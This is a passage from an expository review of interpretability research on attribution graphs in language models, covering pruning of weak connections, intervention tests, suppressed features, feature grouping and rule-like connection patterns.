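Some short graphs also leave out the key step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that position because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens after "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In both cases, the missing step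 is in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

Small circuits can also differ from the model they are meant to explain. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found that pruning could remove attention patterns that were important in the full model, and that some nodes played a different role after pruning.

There isn't always just one small circuit for a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's outputs instead of the activations inside it. If two different sets of about 100 units can both account for a behaviour, their size doesn't show which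 set describes the model's computation. The two sets might also be the same circuit described in different terms, since some features closely match neurons.

### Removing the weak connections together

When we prune connections, we assume the weak ones don't matter. The table shows four invented cases, with the total that the weak connections supply to one feature on each of four inputs.

| Weak connections | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
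|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel out | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vary with the input | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Matter on rare inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

If each connection is small, removing them one at a time would seem harmless in all four cases. Setting their total to zero noticeably changes the feature in every case except the first. Replacing the total with its average has no effect if the total is constant, so any change in the feature shows that the small connections carried information about the input. A test on only the first three inputs could still miss the rare case.

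The experiment has to remove connections instead of features, because the same feature can be a weak input to one target and a strong input to another. It also has to carry the changes through to the model's output, since small shifts in many features could cancel out or add up.

Fillingham and colleagues removed weak connections as a group in a toy transformer, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* did the same in a one-layer model. Neither tested the attribution graph of a large model, and a direct test still seems to be missing.

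*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports a related test on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. For each token and each neuron in one MLP, the researchers kept only the feature that contributed most to the neuron's input and removed the rest. They then measured how much of the model's performance remained, compared with removing all of the MLP's features.

With an ordinary crosscoder, the largest features alone kept only 10 per cent of the performance that the full set recovered. Yet removing only the largest feature hurt performance three times as much as removing the second largest. Someone who tested features one at a time could conclude that the largest accounted for most of the performance, although it was far from sufficient on its own.

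The test removed many sizeable inputs as well as weak ones, because the largest feature in ordinary crosscoders supplied on average only 30 per cent of a neuron's total absolute input. After training with a penalty on the smaller contributions, the largest features alone kept 63 per cent of the recovered performance. The number of contributions that matter therefore depended heavily on the dictionary. A stronger penalty concentrated the computation further but halved the performance of the full reconstruction.

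A small increase in loss can also hide a large omission. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss gets harder to reduce as a model improves. A dictionary that missed half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, might raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. A test of weak connections should therefore also cover particular behaviours, including rare ones.

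*Interpreting LM Parameters*, a paper from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, splits a network's parameters into simple subcomponents. It trains them so that the network behaves the same when many are removed together, even if an adversary chooses which ones. This is a demanding test of cancellation, because the adversary can remove the positive contributions and leave the negative ones.

*Not Explaining GPT-2 Small Forward Passes with Edge-Level* tried to explain complete outputs of GPT-2 Small, with less success, by connecting ordinary SAE features into circuits using the method of Marks and colleagues. It concluded that separate approximations at each layer can't be combined into a full explanation, and that dictionaries spanning several layers are probably necessary. The failure doesn't show that weak connections were the cause, since errors in the dictionaries could have had the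 same effect.

The best way to get a small graph may be to prune a larger one rather than to make features less active. In a joint review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested many combinations of training and pruning on GPT-2 and estimated that the dictionary should have 5 to 10 times as many active features before pruning as the final graph needs. They judged the graphs by the share of influence that passed only through features, so the result shows how to keep influence in a small graph but not whether the discarded influence affected behaviour.

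### How well graphs predict interventions

Another way to test a graph is to change one feature and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and recorded the change in every later feature relative to its original activation. They compared each change with the removed feature's influence on the later feature through all paths in the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that ranking by influence and ranking by measured change gave the same order.

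In the plotted examples, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect. Influence is therefore a useful guide to which single features matter. But the comparison used absolute sizes, so it didn't test whether the graph correctly predicted the direction of each effect. Sources were also removed only one at a time, which can't show what a hundred weak sources do together.

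The researchers also compared the local replacement model with the original more broadly. They made the same small change in both models and measured the resulting changes in their internal activity. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with one another. If the predicted and actual changes have the same length, the error is

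$$\frac{\|u - v\|^2}{\|v\|^2} = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

where $u$ is the predicted change and $v$ the actual one. Predicting no change at all would give an error of 1. The replacement model was therefore much better than nothing, but its prediction was off by an angle of about 37 degrees.

Predictions of what happens after a change got worse over later layers, especially predictions of the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries made worse errors in size, even though they reconstructed the model's activity more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the replacement model fixes the factors that rescale the residual stream.

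The successful interventions in the researchers' case studies don't contradict these results, because they were less demanding tests. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode, a group of features with similar roles, and checked whether other groups became more or less active. They also tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect on the output. A graph can pass this kind of test even if many of its smaller connections are wrong.

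Weak features often have to be changed by a larger amount to show an effect. In the acronym example, the group for the first letter D contains six features, while "say A as the second letter" has only one. Reversing the sign of that one feature barely changed the output, but setting it to −5 times its original activation did change it. Such large changes may reveal a real connection, but they can also take the model outside its normal range.

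Confirming a direct connection between two features may provide little new evidence. When attention is fixed, changing what one feature writes almost automatically changes the input of a later feature that reads it. If the intervention ends at the layer where the later feature reads, the predicted effect is guaranteed. The test is informative when it checks whether the change then affects a third feature and the output.

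A graph can be broadly correct and still fail to predict a model's exact output, as an addition example shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95 to "36+59". When the researchers reversed the features for numbers ending in 6, it answered 98, with the right tens digit but a last digit that fits adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, with a last digit that fits adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. The interventions confirmed that a separate pathway handles the last digit, but not that the graph captured everything that determines that digit.

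### Features that matter because they are off

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but a feature can also matter because other features kept it inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that make Claude decline a question, and features for familiar people and facts that suppress them. Explaining why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, or why it invents an answer about someone else, requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

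The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. They then focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method works when someone can think of a good comparison, but it gives up the graph's ability to reveal mechanisms nobody has guessed.

Including every inactive feature isn't practical. With 10 million features, a ten-token prompt has about 100 million combinations of feature and token, and fewer than a thousand are active at an L0 of 88. Most of the inactive ones would stay off whatever the model was doing, so their connections don't help explain the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active if just one other feature were removed.

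Searching by removing one feature at a time would miss features that many weak inputs suppress together. Suppose a feature activates when its input exceeds 1, and its input would be 3 without suppression. If 50 other features each contribute −0.1, its input falls to −2. Removing any one of them raises it only to −1.9, and turning the feature on would require removing more than 30. The graph of active features omits all 50 connections because the suppressed feature is inactive, although they may have kept the model from saying something. Lindsey and colleagues list the search for important suppressive connections as an open question.

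### Grouping features

Grouping features with the same role reduces the number of connections a person has to read without assuming that the weak ones are zero. If 50 such features each contribute 0.02 to a target, pruning might remove all 50 connections, while grouping shows a single contribution of 1.

Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand. Depending on the prompt, they look for features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words, or have similar connections. They prefer groups whose members promote one another and affect later features in the same direction. Otherwise, contributions of 5 and −4 from the same group would look like a single weak contribution of 1.

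To connect two groups, they average the members' inputs, with less weight on members that get most of their input from their own group:

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} \bar{A}_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

$\bar{A}_{ts}$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and $f_t$ is the share of its input that comes from outside group $T$. Suppose $T$ has two members. The first gets all its input from outside $T$, half of it from $S$. The second gets 80 per cent of its input from the first and 10 per cent from $S$. The connection from $S$ to $T$ is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1)/1.2, or 0.43. A simple average would give 0.3, because it would count the second member's dependence on the first as a separate use of information from outside the group.

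Manual grouping is slow and partly subjective, and it hides differences between the features in a group. It also makes mechanisms hard to compare across prompts, since another prompt may activate different members of the same group. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by how they behave on several related prompts. A language model identifies the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five variations. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", these include sentences about Texas and Austin. The researchers record where each feature is most active, then use fixed rules to assign it one of four roles: a specific word, a broader concept, a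 relationship, or the promotion of an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a group, and features that behave inconsistently across the variations are excluded.

For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. There are about 105,000 possible pairs among the 458 features, but only 28 among the eight groups. A human-made version of the graph has 21 features in five groups. In that version, 30 per cent of the input words' influence on the output passes only through grouped features, compared with 53 per cent in the automatic version. Reading such a graph by hand can take an expert about two hours.

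Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing features for one state and strengthening features for another. The swap succeeded if the model then gave the second state's capital. For comparison, they changed an equal number of random features in the same layers. They also tried a set of the graph's most influential features with the same total influence as the groups.

| Task | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
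|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and counted the best result, while the random control had only three sets of features. This difference can't explain most of the gap for state capitals. The groups contain information that the ranking by influence lacks.

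The swaps provide less evidence about the connections between groups. Strengthening features that directly promote "Austin" can make the model output "Austin" even if the graph is wrong about what normally activates them. Controlling the output also didn't require a complete explanation. With Dallas as the target, swaps using the 21 human-labelled features succeeded for 38 of the other 49 states, compared with 40 for the much larger automatic groups.

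In three of the four tasks, changing the random features lowered the score of the original answer more than changing the labelled groups did, but it rarely produced the intended new answer. A large change to many unrelated features can damage an answer without showing how the model produced it. An experiment that removes weak connections would therefore need a control that changes other connections by a similar amount.

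### Many connections that follow a rule

A dense graph is easier to explain if its connections follow a pattern. For example, a model might have 100 features for the year a war began and 100 for the year it ended, with a connection between every pair. If the connections to later years are all positive and the rest are all negative, the rule "promote years after the starting year" gives the sign of all 10,000 connections. Without a pattern, we would have to list the signs one by one.

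Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied a real version of this task, in which GPT-2 Small had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers chose the task because earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and examined the features that contributed most to the most likely answers.

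Some features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Another was active only for starting years from about 06 to 14 and promoted endings between about 10 and 30. If there are similar features for other ranges, a complete graph of the task could have many narrow features and connections even though one short rule describes the behaviour. The rule wouldn't explain everything, however, because Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even years when the starting year was odd, which has no obvious use in the task.

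A dictionary can create this kind of density by breaking up a simpler structure. Lindsey and colleagues discuss evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. But attribution graphs for addition show features for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not for preserving the shape in which the model stores it, so the transcoder can match the model's answers while replacing one regular operation with many separate features.

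The pattern is harder to notice in single-prompt graphs, so Lindsey and colleagues suggest combining graphs from many prompts, or training dictionaries that preserve the relationships between inputs.

One could test a proposed rule by replacing every connection it covers with the value it predicts, then running the model on new inputs. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the rule has captured what matters about those connections. Repeating the test with the predicted values shuffled would show whether their arrangement mattered. This would be easiest for arithmetic, where researchers can check every input. In ordinary language, a pattern could hold on the chosen examples and fail elsewhere.

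Even if no rule works, we may still be able to limit how much effect the weak connections can have. Suppose a feature activates when its total input exceeds 1, its strong inputs add up to 5, and its weak inputs together never contribute less than −2. The total is then at least 3, so the feature is active whatever the weak inputs are, although they still affect how active it is. The proofs in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* limit the effect of smaller contributions in this way. For a whole model, these limits are still too loose to guarantee anything useful about its performance.
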